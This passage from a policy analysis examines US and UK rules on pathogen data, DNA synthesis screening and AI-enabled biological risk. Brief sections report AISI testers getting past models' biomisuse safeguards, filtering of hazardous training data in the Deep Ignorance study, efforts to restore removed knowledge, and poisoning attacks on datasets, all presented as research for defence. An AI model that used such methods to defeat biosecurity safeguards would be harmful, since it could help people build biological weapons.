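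A federally funded team may therefore train a model on pathogen data and use it to design a new agent, as long as it doesn't plan to make an agent that meets the definition. If the team works with a Chinese institution that counts as an entity of concern, the prohibition can apply to the computational work as well. This exception reflects the aim of denying help to rivals, since the model and its possible misuses are the same in both cases.

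The exemption can be defended. The Congressional Research Service points out that AI-generated designs may not work and have no practical value until someone synthesises and tests them. A rule on computation would also affect far more scientists than a rule on a few dangerous experiments. But a funding ban on synthesis and testing binds only people who want federal money. If the team publishes its data and model, someone else can make and test the design without applying for a grant.

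The policy may indirectly reduce the supply of hazardous data, because some of the experiments that would produce data for the highest Biosecurity Data Level can no longer receive federal funds. The effect is probably partial, because scientists can also measure mutations in isolated viral proteins without making a more dangerous virus. Some infectious disease experts object to the restrictions altogether. They told Infection Control Today (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026) that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

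OSTP also promised to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including in silico research. The group could recommend data controls, but that is not part of its announced task.

### The November 2026 screening policy

The second replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. Two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative describe it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA and RNA inside a laboratory. The government will phase in the rules, with full effect in October 2027.

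A certified supplier must verify its customers and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through screening software that NIST has checked. The supplier must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST's conditions. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

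These conditions are strong by the standards of US biosecurity policy. They resemble managed access because the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order is legitimate, and keeps a record. But they apply only to physical material. A researcher can still download measurements of how a virus spreads without giving a name. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

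The policy also applies only to federally funded work, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from uncertified suppliers. A later administration can revise the rules. NTI's specialists want Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier and requires NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

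## The UK government and the AI Security Institute

In June 2023, four months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the UK government promised to address the risks of biological data. The main result of that promise so far is guidance on access to human genomes. For pathogens, the closest equivalents are a health agency's rules for releasing its own genome data and a research funder's statement on misuse.

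### A promise about "biodata"

In its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), the UK government promised "to minimise the risks from biodata without stifling innovation", where "biodata" is its term for biological data. The strategy is a policy paper and creates no legal duties. The commitment did not specify which data it covered, or whether the risk was misuse, loss of privacy or theft by another state.

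The strategy discusses AI only briefly. Ministers welcomed its use in drug discovery and warned that combining biology with robotics and machine learning created "new cyberbiosecurity risk", broadly the risk of attacks on the computers and data that biologists depend on. They also worried that more people could now do dangerous research cheaply. They planned to work with funders, journals and preprint servers to reduce "information hazards", which could mean asking scientists not to publish some findings.

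However, much of the strategy favours openness. The government pointed out that the UK had uploaded more than 2 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus to the GISAID database by February 2022, a quarter of all those shared worldwide. It also praised DeepMind for releasing more than 200 million protein structures free of charge. Both examples are compatible with narrow controls, because neither collection consists of the functional data that biosecurity researchers worry about most.

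Two years later, the UK government renewed the promise in its first progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), committing to develop "proportionate policy solutions" to the risks of biodata over the next 12 months. With advice from an expert panel, the technology department had chosen five priorities, including "biodata security" and the convergence of engineering biology with technologies such as AI. Officials listed these two as separate topics, but the argument for restricting pathogen data depends on the connection between them.

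### Guidance on human genomes

The UK government published its next progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), on July 14, 2026. In it, the government described its earlier commitment as being about the "misuse of sensitive biodata". The only result it reported on data access was guidance for organisations that hold large amounts of UK genomic data.

The UK government's guidance *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) covers human genomes, not pathogen genomes. It sets out how government-funded data holders should decide who gets access, which security requirements apply, and what to consider when a request comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research involving patients, welcomed the guidance in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The HRA described the main safeguards as secure data environments,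 limits on international access and the "Five Safes", a framework for checking the people, project, setting, data and outputs involved. It thought the guidance timely after recent concerns about data from UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' health and genetic records.

Such controls aim to protect privacy and to keep data from rival states. Zubir Ahmed, a health minister, gave the second reason in a parliamentary answer in January 2026, warning that data "can be exploited by those seeking to counter United Kingdom interests" (Parallel Parliament, *Genomics*, 2026). The guidance does almost nothing to stop a terrorist from making a virus more transmissible, because a British volunteer's genome would be of little use for that. Its methods would also suit hazardous pathogen data, but nobody has announced equivalent guidance for pathogens. The government plans to review whether to give the existing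 guidance legal force.

### Corrupted data and dangerous data

In the 2026 report, the government did warn of a different threat to biological datasets from AI's spread, "poisoning attacks", in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model. A model for designing vaccines might then learn false patterns and recommend designs that don't work.

Controlling who can change a dataset and recording where each entry came from protect against poisoning. Restricting who can read the dataset is much less useful, since a database can block unauthorised edits while letting anyone read it. Managed access is meant to address the opposite problem, that accurate measurements of how a virus spreads are more useful to an attacker than corrupted ones.

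Keir Starmer's government said it would look at options for a law to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities" when Parliament has time. Such a law could cover data, models, laboratories or all three. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister, so the plan may be changed or dropped.

The government plans to build "the most comprehensive and secure pathogen data sets in the world" to detect outbreaks sooner. Officials already have a searchable catalogue of 49 important pathogen datasets and intend to add more than 70 others. Departments should share data with one another by default. The word "secure" suggests that access for outsiders will be restricted, but the report doesn't specify which data the public or AI developers could obtain.

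### How the health agency releases pathogen genomes

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which handles threats to public health, already restricts some pathogen data. It publishes its rules in *Pathogen genomic data sharing*, last updated in August 2025. UKHSA specialists rate the genomes of each pathogen, and a wider group that includes privacy staff confirms the rating.

| Rating | Reason | Release | Examples |
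|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Negligible risk to privacy or biosecurity | Routine publication | COVID-19 virus, seasonal influenza |
| Amber | Risk depends on the context | Case-by-case assessment; possibly only to chosen partners or with fewer details | Tuberculosis, hepatitis C |
| Red | Data would reveal an internationally significant event in the UK | Managed release, with approval from senior staff | All high-consequence infectious diseases |

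UKHSA built this system for purposes other than controlling data on dangerous pathogens, although it resembles a tiered system for doing that. The assessment form includes a question about biosecurity, and the example given is a release that reveals an outbreak before the authorities have recognised it or told their partners. AI does not appear in the rules. UKHSA therefore routinely publishes genomes of the COVID-19 virus, although the Biosecurity Data Levels would require at least basic access checks for new sequences from such viruses.

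The rules also cover only genome sequences, not functional data. Assessors must confirm that the pathogen circulates naturally and that no laboratory has modified it, so the procedure isn't designed for the experimental results at the top of the Biosecurity Data Levels. UKHSA could still adapt it fairly easily, because assessors must already consider biosecurity risks beyond the form's one example, and the agency has the people, categories and approval process.

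### The research funder's rules on misuse

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, addresses misuse more directly in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, which it updated on June 2, 2026. The statement sets conditions and expectations for people who receive UKRI money. It isn't a law, but it includes a reminder of the laws on dangerous pathogens.

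UKRI's examples of research with potential misuse risk include sharing biological data about known or anticipated "sequences of concern", a term from the government's synthesis screening guidance. They also include "unrestricted access" to predictive, computational and synthesis technologies that could enable risky research. A scientist who plans to post such data online, or to release a model without safeguards, should therefore treat the release itself as a possible risk, although UKRI does not prohibit either.

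Applicants have to identify how someone might misuse their work and explain how they will manage the risk. They must weigh the risks against the benefits when they first plan the project, and consider safer methods before riskier ones. During the project they must watch for new dangers and tell UKRI about any significant increase in risk. Before they share data or findings, they must consider national and biological security.

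UKRI promises that declaring a risk will not count against an application, which is sensible because applicants would otherwise have a reason not to declare it. Reviewers must raise any concerns, and UKRI can then consult more experts, require a formal risk assessment or make the grant conditional on a review by a local safety committee.

The statement's sections on researchers' duties and funding conditions set no penalty for ignoring them. UKRI can add special conditions to a risky grant and reserve the right to check on the project, so enforcement depends largely on the terms of each award. The US screening policy is much stricter on this point, since violators can lose their federal funding.

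UKRI also leaves the hardest decision, whether to publish a particular dataset, to researchers and their universities. It expects them to share responsibly while following its open research policies, and it may demand faster sharing in a public health emergency. Its statement sets no tiers or thresholds to help a virologist decide whether to publish measurements of immune escape, so two careful universities could reach opposite decisions about similar datasets.

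Still, UKRI's statement is broader than US policy in one respect. It covers the use of AI and molecular modelling in research on pathogens and toxins even without laboratory work, whereas the US research policy of July 2026 exempts most purely computational work. This broader scope does not make UKRI's policy tougher, because UKRI asks scientists to manage the risk, while the US policy bans funding.

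The statement applies to UKRI-funded work anywhere in the world. It does not cover research that companies, charities or other public bodies fund without UKRI, including much of the health research that the National Institute for Health and Care Research supports. It also does not bind people who later download a dataset from a public archive.

UKRI's rules would also apply to any datasets it funds under the AI for Science Strategy, which the government published in November 2025. The strategy treats better data as one of the foundations of AI-driven science, along with computing power and skilled people. Its first mission is drug discovery. Earlier in 2025, the government backed OpenBind, a project to produce training data for drug design by measuring how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. In the 2026 biosecurity report, ministers cited the strategy when calling for more use of AI in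 disease surveillance, and did not mention any biosecurity condition on the data.

Drug-binding measurements are very different from data on which mutations help a virus spread, and most drug discovery data would probably fall outside any narrow controls. But the government could attach access terms to any riskier data it funds.

### The AI Security Institute's research

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models. According to the government's 2025 report, the UK now has a permanent capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, and has worked with companies on the risks. AISI's findings are advice and evidence, and do not bind developers.

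In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that non-experts with access to a general-purpose model were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory than non-experts who had only the internet. AISI also tested safeguards against biological misuse, and the time its testers needed to get past them rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart.

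These results about chatbots are important, though someone with a feasible plan would still have to make the virus. They provide little evidence about functional data. A chatbot helps a novice mostly by explaining what people have already written, while the argument for data controls is that a biological AI model could learn something no one has written down. A government might reasonably worry about both, but restricting new virology datasets would not stop a chatbot from explaining old methods.

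Researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, have studied removing hazardous text from training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered the training text for some models and left it unfiltered for others as a comparison. The filter quickly searched for suspicious terms, then checked the flagged documents more closely.

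Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics related to biological threats, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after a model's main training usually fail much sooner, so filtering is promising for openly released models, which anyone can modify.

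The experiment also showed an important limit of filtering, which was that the models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering changed what the models learned in training, but the documents were still available to anyone who looked for them.

Filtering one model's training data and restricting access to data differ mainly in whom they affect. A developer can filter without a new law and without reducing other scientists' access to the data, but the decision doesn't bind other developers. Access controls apply to every developer who would otherwise have obtained the data, including those with no interest in safety, but they also burden legitimate scientists.

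The two measures can support each other, because undoing a filter, as researchers partly did with Evo 2, requires the removed data or something close to it. But the *Deep Ignorance* models were language models, so their resistance to retraining may not carry over to models of DNA and proteins.

### The safeguards reported in August 2026

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that ministers were considering new safeguards against AI-enabled bioweapons. The article, which The Star ran as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The government had not announced any measures, and its spokesperson said only that it was "actively weighing at all times what more may be needed".

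One option was to amend existing law to require synthesis screening. Providers would have to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. The UK has had voluntary guidance on screening since 2024, and the July report had already promised a decision on whether to make it law. A legal duty could cover privately funded buyers, whom the US funding rules do not, but it would apply only to synthetic DNA and would not restrict data.

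The other option ministers were considering was to intervene in how closely AI companies work with academic institutions that hold large genome sequencing datasets. This could limit access, since a partnership may give a company data it could not download, or help from scientists who understand the data. But The Star's article does not specify whether the datasets contain human or pathogen genomes. If they are human, the policy might mainly protect privacy or national control over a valuable resource. A limit on partnerships would also not restrict data in public databases, or stop a small group from training a model without an academic partner.

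Burnham had meanwhile decided to disband the technology department, which had led the work on responsible innovation and set up the expert panel that discussed biodata. He promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to the cabinet. Another department can take over its work, but the change came just as the government had to decide what to do about legislation.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On October 24, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced the government's largest project on AI and biosecurity. The lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses advanced AI to strengthen defences against biological threats. It will first work on detecting new threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. UKHSA, the animal health agency and the defence laboratory at Porton Down will work with it.

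The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. The announcement gave no director, site, start date or period over which the government would spend its money.

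The plan does not restrict biological data, but it does include managed access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab "trusted" access to theirs, and Google DeepMind may do the same. Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biological AI models. The companies can decide who uses their most capable systems, but they can't control who uses pathogen data in public archives.

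The lab will probably need a lot of pathogen data, and its vaccine work could produce more. The Cabinet Office has promised a scientific advisory committee but has not set out who may use the lab's data, whether partners may train models on it, or which results the lab will publish.
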